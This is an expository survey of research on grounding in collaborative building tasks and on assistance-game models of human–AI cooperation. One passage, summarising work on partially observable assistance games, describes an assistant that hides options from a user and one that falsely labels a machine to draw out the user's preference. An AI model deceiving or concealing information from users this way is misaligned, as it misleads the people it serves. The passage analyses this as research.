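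Clark and Krych chose these eight pairs because their gestures were the clearest on video, so people may usually coordinate less smoothly than these clips show. The limit on how long a director can wait seemed to lie between 0.3 and 1 second, but this is uncertain because nobody asked the builders when they began to doubt.

### Checking understanding and tracking the task

A director who can see the blocks learns whether the builder has understood the last instruction and how far the building has got. The Lego barrier hid both. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) distinguish the two in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* with an example from surgery. A nurse who sees a surgeon nick an artery can get the suture materials ready before anyone asks, because she is tracking the state of the task. A teacher who sees from a pupil's working that he has misread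 the question, and rephrases it, is checking understanding.

The same researchers had already studied both uses with puzzles on a computer screen. In *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2004), 12 pairs of students arranged four coloured pieces from a set of eight. The director saw the target and, depending on the condition, saw the builder's work live, saw it with a three-second delay, or did not see it at all.

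Pairs took 52 seconds per puzzle with the live view, 70 with the delayed view and 77 with none. The last two times did not differ reliably, so a three-second delay removed most or all of the live view's benefit. In later work, the same team varied the delay continuously and found that communication began to break down when the delay exceeded about one second, which is close to the limit Clark and Krych estimated for a director's reply.

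For half the pairs, the pieces slowly changed colour, so "the red one" might be orange a few seconds later. The live view helped these pairs most. Words may be enough when everyone can see stable objects with obvious names.

The builders' own screens were the same in all conditions, but their speech depended on what the director could see. Without a shared view, builders used more words, described their moves, and said more than twice as often that they had understood. Builders who considered only their own point of view would have had no reason to change how they spoke. This difference is evidence against the idea that people plan their speech without regard to their partners. The evidence is limited, though, because the experimenters told each pair in advance what the director would see, which gave builders plenty of time to adjust.

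A shared view also reveals differences in language that neither partner suspected. Gergle and colleagues give the example of a director who tells the builder to put a piece "kitty-corner" to another, meaning diagonally, and then sees the builder put it directly above. The director learns that they don't share the expression, and can describe the position in other words. Without the shared view, the builder might sincerely say "done" after misplacing the piece.

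Even an honest report can be ambiguous. In one of the 2013 puzzles, the director could not see the builder's screen and was describing a piece with a complicated tartan pattern. The builder said "I got it", which could mean either that he understood the description or that he had picked up the piece. The director kept describing the pattern until the builder said it again. When the director had a live view of the builder's screen, pairs took hardly any longer on tartan pieces than on plain ones, but without that view the tartan pieces took much longer.

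Gergle and colleagues then interfered with one use of the view at a time to separate their effects. In one experiment, they rotated the director's picture of the target and the builder's work by 90 degrees. The director could still see whether the two matched, but "to the left" no longer meant the same thing to both partners. In another, they showed the director only a small part of the work area. The partners could still use the same words for what they both saw, but the director found it harder to keep track of the whole puzzle. Gergle and colleagues conclude that visual information helps with each task independently.

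The separation is probably not complete. A director with a rotated picture may need extra effort to plan the next move, and one with a small window may miss the action that would have revealed a misunderstanding. But the distinction is useful for thinking about an assistant, because software with a perfect record of every block can track the task as well as anyone and still fail to detect whether the human believes it has understood.

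Repairing a bicycle is closer to ordinary work. In *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003), 60 students made three repairs. Some worked alone, while others had help from a remote expert, who acted as director. Expert help cut the average time per repair from 16.5 minutes to 7.5 and raised the quality score from 51% to 79%. Letting the expert see the work through a camera on the student's head made no measurable difference to speed or quality.

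The camera changed what the partners said. Experts who could see the bicycle offered more help without being asked and clarified their own instructions more often. Students who knew the expert could see them spent less time reporting what they were holding or had just finished.

When students did describe something, experts followed with help 56% of the time when they had video, but only 42% when they had sound alone. Over an audio link, "I've got the pliers" may just keep the expert informed. If the expert can already see the pliers, the student presumably has some other reason for mentioning them, such as not knowing what to do next. To interpret the remark correctly, the expert has to consider what the student thinks the expert can see.

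The equipment may explain why video did not make pairs faster. The camera showed only part of the scene, and the expert could not point at anything in it. Gergle and colleagues describe a related bicycle study from 2000 in which the camera also slipped on people's heads. They report that pairs working side by side were much faster than pairs with only an audio link, but video again gave no advantage. It seems that a view saves time only if it is good enough and quick enough, although people adapt their conversation even to a much poorer view.

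### From single blocks to whole towers

The Lego pairs never built the same model twice, so they had little reason to develop names for anything. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on what happens when the same structures recur.

The first took place online. In each trial, the director saw two towers, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, and typed instructions of up to 100 characters. The builder placed blocks but could not write back or move a block after placing it. The director saw each block appear. There were three towers in all, and every pair came up once in each of four rounds.

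McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues had already described this experiment in *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (2021). Both papers report on the same 49 pairs, so their findings about people count as one piece of evidence.

Maeda and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that goes down both for missing blocks and for blocks in the wrong place. The average rose from 0.88 in the first round, which is equivalent to about one misplaced block, to 0.98 in the last. Meanwhile, directors used fewer words and changed what they referred to:

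| References per trial | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| To single blocks (8 in each scene) | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| To whole towers (2 in each scene) | 0.6 | 1.1 |

By the last round, the average director described one tower as a unit and the other block by block. The first-round figures add up to more than the eight blocks in the scene, since 0.6 towers would cover between two and three blocks in addition to the 7.3. So directors must have described some blocks twice, once individually and once as part of a tower. One director ended a list of single blocks by saying that they would "form a long looking C". By round four, a message might call a whole tower a "long C" or a "long L".

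All the pairs saw the same three towers, but their vocabularies became less alike over the four rounds. Each pair settled on names that worked for the two of them, much as the tangram pairs had.

In the tangram studies, builders helped choose the names. The online builders could not say anything, but names still emerged, apparently because the director could see from the blocks whether a name had worked. This suggests that visible action can replace spoken acceptance, at least for simple shapes. But the result applies only to pairs who managed the task. Maeda and colleagues began with 73 pairs and excluded 24, either because they built too inaccurately or because someone reported being confused or not fluent in English. One-way instructions may have failed for some of the excluded pairs.

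The second experiment added speech and gesture. Forty people worked in pairs, in separate rooms, wearing augmented-reality headsets that overlaid images on their surroundings. The director saw a virtual tower of three Lego blocks and recorded a spoken message while gesturing. The builder replayed the message, saw the director's hands hovering over the real table, and built the tower. The director then received a photograph of the result and could send a correction. Each of three towers appeared once in every round, each time in a new position and orientation.

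The success rate rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the fourth, and both the messages and the building became faster. In the first round, directors usually described the blocks first and mentioned a name for the whole tower near the end. This order makes sense because the builder can already see the finished shape when they hear its name. In later rounds, directors used the name early.

Learning the names went along with a change in how the builders worked. In the first round, 19 of the 20 placed the blocks on the grid one at a time. In the fourth, 11 assembled the whole tower first and then put it in position. Someone watching only the grid would have seen nothing for a while and then three blocks at once, and could easily have misread the pause if they expected one block at a time.

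A name like "the C" does not indicate where the tower goes or which way it faces, both of which changed from round to round. By the last round, directors more often gave the tower's position both in words and with their hands. Maeda and colleagues suggest that directors did this to emphasise what was new. The trend for orientation was similar but could have been due to chance.

The directors developed different habits. When describing the positions of single blocks, eight of the 20 moved towards short phrases such as "here" with a gesture, while four largely stopped gesturing and relied on words. Each style can work well with a partner who expects it, so an assistant would have to find out which style a person uses.

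### What should a formal model reproduce?

All these experiments involve a fairly narrow kind of teamwork. The researchers assigned the roles, and in the Lego, puzzle and tower studies one partner knew the whole target while the other handled the pieces. The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus divides knowledge in the same way, although its builders can type questions. If only Ana knew where the door went and only Ben knew how many blocks they had, neither could simply confirm or reject the other's moves, and each might be wrong about what the other knew.

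The targets were also fixed, so directors could not change the design halfway through or adopt the builder's ideas. Most sessions lasted about an hour or less, many of the participants were students, and every structure was either right or wrong. The experiments therefore show more about how partners communicate a goal than about how they arrive at one or work together over months.

Even for this kind of building, a formal model has a good deal to explain:

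- **Actions that also ask questions.** Builders held blocks over a possible position when the director could see them, and did not do so when a barrier was in the way.
- **Meanings that depend on what the partner can see.** The bicycle experts were more likely to treat a student's description as a request for help when they could already see what it described.
- **Informative pauses.** Directors gave more information when a builder held back, and builders seem to have taken a slow reply as a "no".
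- **Effort that varies with the evidence.** Lego pairs kept their mistakes rare when the director could not see the blocks, but needed twice the time and twice the words.
- **Evidence that goes out of date.** A view that was three seconds old was little or no better than none for pairs solving puzzles.
- **Larger units with local names.** Pairs who kept meeting the same towers began to name them as wholes, different pairs chose different names, and many builders began to assemble whole towers before placing them.

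## What do assistance games assume that both players already know?

The Lego directors had to find out, block by block, what their builders had seen and understood. In an assistance game, the definition settles much of this before the first move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the game from eight parts:

| Part | What it is | In the block house |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | every arrangement of the blocks |
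| Aᴴ | the human's possible actions | Ana places or removes a block |
| Aᴿ | the assistant's possible actions | Ben does the same, or waits |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | a block usually stays where someone puts it |
| Θ | the possible values of the goal parameter θ, which only the human observes | the plans Ana might have in mind |
| R | the reward that both players receive, given the state, both actions and θ | plus one for a correct block, minus one for a wrong one |
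| P₀ | the prior, or the probability of each starting state and goal | the table is empty, and one plan in four has a door |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | a correct block counts for more now than later |

The players want policies that make the expected value of this sum as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward from the first step, r₁ from the second, and so on:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

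If γ is 0.9, a correct block three steps from now counts for 0.73 of a point.

A game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn at random from P₀. Only Ana learns the goal. At each step, both players look at the blocks and choose an action at the same time. Both receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and T determines the next arrangement. In the version that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, the human acts first and the assistant sees that action before choosing its own.

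Ben receives the reward but doesn't see it, because the assistant's policy can depend only on past states and actions. If he could see the score, he could put a block in the gap, lose a point, and conclude that Ana wanted a door.

### Is the human part of the environment?

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), an earlier model, also has a hidden goal but treats the human's policy as a fixed part of the environment, much like the physics of the blocks. In one example, a computer user is looking for the right folder to save a file in. The assistant knows which folders exist, watches the user's clicks, and offers shortcuts. The user's policy gives the probability of each click for each goal and current state, and it doesn't have to be a good policy. Because the policy is fixed, the assistant's problem is a POMDP.

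This user never teaches the assistant, because the clicks depend only on the goal and the current folder. They are the same whether the assistant has already guessed the destination or is badly wrong about it. On the other hand, the model assumes very little about the user, who doesn't even need to know that the assistant is trying to infer anything.

The assistant needs an accurate model of the user, and Fern and colleagues expect that it usually won't have one at the start. Their assistant knows only the set of possible goals. It has to learn how often the user pursues each goal and how the user goes about it, starting from the assumption that the user is close to rational. In tests with people in two simple computer games, the assistant substantially reduced the work they had to do.

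Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player, whose policy can depend on everything both players have done so far. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task to illustrate how this changes the human's behavior. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two pieces of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. The human and the assistant each prepare one ingredient at a time. A human who ignores the assistant can just start with the meat, since both recipes need it. A human who expects the assistant to draw conclusions from their choice has a reason to start with an ingredient that helps it tell which recipe they want.

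This makes the assistant's problem harder. The human's behaviour changes with the assistant's plan, so the assistant can no longer treat that behaviour as fixed.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that a human can gain by accepting a loss to teach the assistant. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and all values are equally likely at the start. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

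Suppose first that the human thinks only about those two items. This human makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 1/2. An assistant that sees two paperclips therefore concludes that θ is between 1/2 and 1, with an average of 3/4. On average, 90 paperclips are then worth 67.5, 50 of each is worth 50, and 90 staples are worth 22.5, so the assistant makes 90 paperclips. By the same reasoning, it responds to two staples with 90 staples. The human would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2, and the assistant would then make 50 of each, because that is worth 50 while 90 of either kind is worth 45.

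Now suppose that the human knows how the assistant will respond. As Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out, the human is then choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Assistant makes | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

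The human should make one of each when 51 is at least 92θ and at least 92(1 − θ). The first condition holds when θ is at most 51/92 and the second when θ is at least 41/92, so θ must be between about 0.446 and 0.554.

At θ = 0.52, for example, the human's own two items are worth 1.04 if both are paperclips and 1 if there is one of each. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 but gets the assistant to make 50 of each instead of 90 paperclips, which raises the total from 47.84 to 51.

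The assistant has no reason to change its responses once the human starts doing this. After seeing one of each, it still puts the average of θ at 1/2, so 50 of each is still best. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other.

The average gain in this example is tiny. The human's behaviour changes for only about 11% of the possible goals, and the average reward across all goals rises from 69 to about 69.3. Teaching matters more when the assistant has more to learn. Hadfield-Menell also simulated a human who knew how the robot would learn and steered it across a grid to show it which places were valuable. When the human headed straight for the best place, the robot later scored 11.3 points less than one that was given the goal. When the human took a route designed to teach, the gap was 0.2 points. With ten features to learn instead of three, the gaps were 16.1 and 4.3 points.

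The benefit depends on the human knowing that, and real people may not. If the assistant had treated one of each as a mistake and made 90 paperclips, the human at θ = 0.52 would have given up 0.04 in reward without gaining anything.

### Turning two players into one

Problems in which several players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider what the others have seen, what they believe, and what they think everyone else believes. General methods for finding the best policies can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

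Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, use the information that players share to reduce the number of policies to compare. In their simplest example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each then chooses between two actions. A controller needs a response to four combinations of bits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare. The same problem can be given to a coordinator who sees only the shared bit and gives each controller a rule for using its private bit. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules for each of the shared bit's two values, so the coordinator has only 32 pairs to compare.

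Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this to the assistance game, where the goal is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. The coordinator sees the states and actions but not the goal. At each step, it tells the assistant what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. In the kitchen, the rule might be "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich."

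Both players see everything the coordinator would see, so each can work out what it would tell them, and nobody has to play that role. The coordinator's rule gives the human an action for each possible goal, and the human takes the one for the real goal. The assistant knows the rule too. If the rule has the human prepare bread only when the goal is a sandwich, the assistant can conclude from the bread that the human wants a sandwich, even though soup also needs bread.

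Their Theorem 1 establishes that any pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator's policy that earns the same reward. The coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of just the state of the world and the goal. The best policy in a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator's belief about the goal is the same as the assistant's. This leads to Corollary 1, which is that some optimal pair of policies has the form

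human's action = πᴴ(s, b, θ)  and  assistant's action = πᴿ(s, b),

where s is the current state and b is the assistant's belief. Ben doesn't need to remember the order in which Ana moved her blocks, provided that his belief already reflects it.

The coordinator still has many instructions to choose from. In the kitchen, each player has four options, including doing nothing. With two recipes there are 4² = 16 rules for the human, and combining each with one of the assistant's four actions gives 64 instructions. With ten recipes there would be more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoid this growth by calculating the human's best action for each recipe directly from the assistant's plan, so the planner searches only the assistant's four actions. Their method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the planner knows how the probability of each action depends on its value.

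### Why the human must know what the assistant believes

The human's policy, like the assistant's, depends on the assistant's belief b. To follow that policy, the human has to work out b from the prior, the history of states and actions, and the human model the assistant uses to interpret that history.

In the block task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, an assistant that started with a probability of 1/4 for shape A built B even after the human placed a block at the side. If it had started at 1/2, the same move would have raised the probability of A to 2/3, and the assistant would have built A. A human who is wrong about the assistant's starting probability can therefore make a sensible move and get the wrong shape.

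The standard game rules out this mistake because both players can do the same calculation and each knows that the other can. That makes the assistant's belief common knowledge in the strict sense. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies common knowledge as the condition required to reduce a game to a single-agent problem. It also warns that two agents can exchange their estimates and still disagree, unless the exchange becomes common knowledge.

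In the standard game, the assistant has no private information, so its actions can't tell the human anything about its belief that the human couldn't already calculate. For grounding, this means that an assistant playing optimally has no reason to acknowledge what the human says or does, since that would waste a move. It may still have reasons to wait or ask a question, because those can bring in information about the goal.

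### What the players share by stipulation

Assistance games assume that both players know which goals are possible. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities, so an assistant can never come to believe in a goal to which it gave zero probability at the start. If Ben's list contained only houses without doors, he would never consider a door, however many blocks Ana lifted. Human partners get most of their list from general experience and from whoever set the task, but they also extend it as they go. Ben did this when he asked "the door?", a possibility he had not considered a few seconds earlier.

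Both players also know the prior, P₀. A reviewer of the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this strange and suggested that P₀ might be the robot's own initial belief. That reading is more natural, but the human would then have to guess where the belief starts and could not calculate b exactly. People use shared background, such as a common profession or an earlier job together, to estimate what their partners expect, and then test the estimate by trying something. The tangram directors did this with each new builder, without exact probabilities.

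The game also lets both players see the whole state and each other's actions. People have to arrange this, by sitting where both can see the table or by holding a block up and waiting for the other to look. The tangram directors could not rely on this with builders who had watched by video. Two people looking at the same block may still describe it differently, but the game assumes that both players already divide the scene into the same objects and actions.

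The most demanding assumption is that the players know each other's policies. Playing an optimal pair of policies requires players who "can coordinate perfectly before H observes θ", where H is the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though the solutions might help train people to be better teachers. Human partners mostly learn each other's policies while they work. Ana already had her plan when she and Ben began to settle what a lifted block meant, and the pairs who repeatedly built the same towers needed several rounds to agree on names for them. Hadfield-Menell notes that when several pairs of policies are optimal, two of them can give the same human action opposite meanings, so players who choose different pairs may fail even though each is following an optimal policy.

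*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who start without this prior agreement. They have no common language and have to learn their policies separately over many rounds. Unlike Ben, their assistant sees the reward after each round. The paper gives learning methods that guarantee an average reward close to 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Even a small amount of agreed background helps. The shortfall from the 63% shrinks much faster if the players begin with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, though someone still has to supply that table.

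The game also assumes that the human knows θ and the robot does not. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) instead studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they want.

### When each player sees only part of the world

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption that both players see everything. It adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that gives the probability of each pair of observations after every step. A player's policy can then depend only on what that player has seen and done. This is closer to the situation of the Lego pairs with a barrier between them.

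Now the assistant may know things that the human does not, so the human may no longer be able to calculate the assistant's belief. Corollary 1 does not hold in general, and finding an optimal pair of policies is again as hard as for any team with private information. The human can still form accurate probabilities about the state of the world, but only if they know the assistant's policy, or at least how likely each possible policy is.

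The assistant may now have a reason to show what it has done. In one example, it tries to install software on a remote machine, and the installation fails half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains the pair 1 point if the installation worked and loses them 2 if it did not. The machine keeps no log by default, and without one the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the human should not run it. If the assistant switches the log on before installing, the human can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the pair gains half a point on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures, although it gets no reward for openness itself.

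The assistant can also have a reason to hide things. Suppose a human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system. It cannot send a message, but it can remove versions from the list, so its best option is to remove the ones that won't work. A human who knows this policy learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. A human who doesn't know it will still pick a version that works, but may wrongly conclude that the missing versions are not available. Whether the same action misleads the human therefore depends on whether the assistant's policy is common ground.

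Hiding can also draw information out of the human. In another example, the assistant wants to know whether a user prefers machines with fast graphics processors or fast ordinary ones, but only machines with fast ordinary processors are on offer. It could find out by falsely presenting one of these as a graphics machine and watching which the user picks. An honest solution would work just as well, with the user picking the first machine to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because the user and the assistant would need to have agreed on the code beforehand, and the user would have to ignore any preference between the machines on offer.

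Both reasons for hiding disappear if the players can send each other unlimited messages without spending time or effort. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this describes real assistants, even those that can write to their users. The human has to spend time and effort on messages, and the two will sometimes misunderstand each other.

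## How much can an assistant learn from actions alone?

When the players can't send messages, the assistant can learn only from the human's moves. The building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac is small enough that we can work out exactly what one move can reveal. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, then the assistant places the other. They earn a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

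### What a literal assistant concludes

A literal assistant interprets moves as if the human worked alone, so it expects a side block every time from someone who wants A and half the time from someone who wants B. If b is its starting probability for A, then after a side block Bayes' rule gives

b × 1 ÷ (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

For b = 0.2, this probability is 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or one third. The assistant does best by finishing whichever shape it considers more likely, so it will finish A only if the probability is above one half. That requires 4b to exceed 1 + b, so b must be above one third.

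Below that value, the assistant builds B whatever the human does. If the human places a block at the side, the assistant adds one on top, and if the human places a block on top, the assistant adds one at the side.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call 2b ÷ (1 + b) an inference ceiling, because the assistant's belief in A can't rise above it even if the assistant assumes the human never makes mistakes. The ceiling exists because every good first move for A is also a good first move for B. It is higher when B has more good first moves. If a person building B had ten equally good moves instead of two, the same side block would raise the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.71, because someone who wanted B would rarely choose it.

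### An assistant that expects teaching

A pragmatic assistant assumes that the human chose the move partly to inform it. To work out what such a human would do, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up four levels of reasoning:

1. A human working alone makes any move that suits the goal.
2. A literal assistant expects that human.
3. A teaching human expects a literal assistant, and picks the move that will lead to the best result with it.
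4. A pragmatic assistant expects the teaching human.

Only the pragmatic assistant actually plays, and it imagines the other three.

There is a difficulty at level 3. When b is 0.2, a literal assistant that never slips builds B whatever the human does. A human who wants A then scores 0 with either move, and one who wants B scores 2 with either move, so neither has any reason to prefer one. The method therefore has the teaching human expect a literal assistant that sometimes picks the worse option. With a moderate amount of randomness, the literal assistant finishes A after a side block 34% of the time, and wrongly puts a second block on top 12% of the time. The teaching human can then expect these rewards:

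| | Human places a block at the side | Human places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Human wants A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Human wants B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Now a human who wants A should choose the side, and one who wants B should choose the top. The pragmatic assistant can do the same calculation, so when it sees a side block, it gives that move a probability of 1 under A and 0 under B. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of 0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 1. The assistant would be certain of A after this one move from any starting probability above zero.

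People could arrive at the same code by simpler reasoning. A block on top fits only B, so anyone who wanted B and was trying to be clear would put it there. A block at the side must therefore mean A.

In both cases the pragmatic assistant puts its own block at the side, which completes A if the human placed a side block and B if the human placed a top block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant corrigible, meaning open to correction, because the human can steer it to either goal regardless of its initial beliefs.

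### When is one move enough?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning yields an optimal pair of policies, but only under demanding conditions.

An assistant can't tell two goals apart if the same move is the best signal for both. Two possible moves can separate at most two goals, so the example would no longer work with a third shape. For the same reason, the assistant couldn't identify one house among thousands of possible plans from a single block.

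The pair must also be able to get as much reward when the human signals the goal as they would if the assistant had known it from the start. The paperclip game doesn't meet this condition, because the human gives up some reward to teach the assistant.

The assistant becomes certain only if the human almost always picks the better move. Suppose that humans with the rewards in the table choose the side for A 99% of the time and the top for B 90% of the time. A side block then raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.71, so the assistant builds A. If humans make these choices only 71% and 61% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.31, and the assistant builds B. When the imagined literal assistant is more reliable, the human's choice affects the result less, so the human has to be more precise.

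Finally, the human has to reason as the model assumes, or at least act as if they did. This means expecting the assistant to draw conclusions from their actions and correctly predicting what those conclusions will be.

Signalling through movement often takes people extra effort. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, give the example of a volleyball player who exaggerates a movement so that teammates can see which way the pass will go. In their model, the player weighs the extra effort against how uncertain the teammates are. This fits their earlier experiments, in which partners who knew the goal modified their movements at first and stopped when the other person became less uncertain. The review *Joint Action* describes similar studies in which leaders lifted their hands higher than necessary to help followers recognise the target.

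The extra effort of signalling through actions may be useful, because a signal that takes no extra effort can be hard to recognise. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed people the path of a dot that represented someone walking. Viewers were more likely to consider the path communicative if it made little sense as a way of getting anywhere, especially if the walker repeated it. When barriers in the display gave the same paths a practical purpose, average ratings fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

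By this standard, a side block doesn't look like a message, since a person building A alone would have made the same move. How people interpret a move depends a good deal on whether it is a message. In the experiments of *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, listeners drew much the same inferences from gaze and pointing as from words, but not when the gestures weren't part of an intentional communicative act. A pragmatic assistant therefore needs some other reason to think that the human is teaching.

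### Messages in the kitchen

Earlier work on pragmatic assistants used longer games, in which the human could also signal by not acting. In one example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that the goal is salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn the human waits. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, and switches to soup. Given the same human behaviour, a literal robot fails to work out the goal.

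Fisac and colleagues look for two policies that fit each other, instead of stopping after four levels. The human chooses moves based on how the robot will interpret them, and the robot interprets them based on how the human chooses. In simulations with four recipes, a fairly reliable human and a pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time. A human who acted as if working alone succeeded with a literal robot 46% of the time. When the human's choices were much noisier, the two rates were 29% and 24%, so expecting the human to teach helped the robot little.

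Malik and colleagues' shortcut made such policies much faster to compute. The older exact method took over six minutes with two ingredients and three recipes, and it ran out of memory with four recipes. The new method solved a game with six recipes in about a third of a second. In the solution to their sandwich-or-soup game, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich starts by doing nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

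The high success rates come from simulated humans who behave as the robot expects. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, who each had two turns to prepare a dish with a virtual robot. The pragmatic robot did clearly better with five possible recipes, but not with fewer. Ten of the 12 preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said she always tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

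This is some evidence that people teach through their actions when the task calls for it. But the experimenters had told the participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was only an "observer". The participants therefore didn't have to discover how the robot would interpret them, which the theory assumes people already know. Most participants were also young men with technical backgrounds.

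### What if the human isn't teaching?

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue that it is safer for a robot to be literal. They prove that the four combinations of human and assistant rank in the same order in any game with a shared reward, although some may tie. The table gives the average rewards for the block task when b is 0.2. It also gives success rates from a simulation by Malik and colleagues in which the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot expects this.

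| Human | Assistant | Average reward in the block task | Correct recipes in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 2.0 | 97% |
| Teaching | Literal | 1.6 | 75% |
| Working alone | Literal | 1.6 | 48% |
| Working alone | Pragmatic | 1.2 | 41% |

The proof compares each pair of neighbouring rows in turn. A pragmatic assistant is the best response to a teaching human, so replacing it with a literal one can't improve the result. With a literal assistant, a teaching human does at least as well as a human working alone, because the teaching is meant to improve the result with that assistant. A literal assistant is the best response to a human working alone, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't improve the result.

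The block task shows how the worst combination fails. A human working alone who wants B puts the block at the side half the time, without intending it as a signal. The pragmatic assistant takes this as a request for A and builds the wrong shape.

Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. The participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away points, and a robot had to infer from their route which colours were safe. Some participants were only trying to score well. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that this learner's points would add to their own bonus.

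As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. But it did no better than the literal robot with people who were teaching, which the theory doesn't predict. It did slightly worse, although that difference could be chance. It had done better in simulations with ideal teachers.

Part of the explanation is that people taught in different ways. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a human model that predicted people's routes much better did not improve its guesses about which tiles were safe.

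Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, even if its assumptions about the human are wrong. This is true in their block task. When b is 0.2, the literal assistant builds B every time. With the pragmatic assistant, a human who knows nothing about the code always gets A when they want it, and gets B half the time.

In their ranking, Milli and Dragan also assume that the prior is correct. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 for A, but people actually want A half the time. With humans who work alone, the literal assistant earns 1 point on average and the pragmatic one earns 1.5. The two assistants differ only when their starting probability for A is below one third, because above that they respond to each move in the same way. Below one third, the pragmatic assistant does better whenever people want A more than a third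 of the time.

Both arguments hold, since one is about the average result and the other is about what the human can achieve. If someone uses an assistant once and its prior is accurate, the literal one is the safer choice. If they use a pragmatic assistant repeatedly, they can learn that a side block means A, and the assistant will then build whichever shape they want. Experience would not help them get A from a literal assistant that keeps starting from 0.2.

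The assistant could also try to find out which kind of human it is working with. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues studied a similar problem with spoken-style instructions rather than moves (*When Contextual Inference Fails*, 2026). Two simulated directors sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. The builder could always fill the gap correctly for one director by continuing as before, but doing so for the other was wrong in eight of 12 cases.

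Human builders lost confidence in the unreliable director's incomplete instructions while still trusting the complete ones. The confidence ratings of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models from 2025, shifted in the same way but less, and the shift had almost no effect on what the models did. When they could give up a few points to ask a question, GPT-5.1 hardly ever asked, and Gemini asked each director about 12 questions. An assistant can apparently register that one partner's omissions mean little and still treat both partners alike.

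### A block placed and a block held up

The side block is a communicative action, and so is a Lego builder's holding a block over the model. But Clark and Krych take the held block to mean "Does it go here?", and the builder can still move it if the director says no. In their video clips, builders held blocks over a first position 73 times and then tried another position 61 times. They tried an average of 1.8 positions per block, and as many as six.

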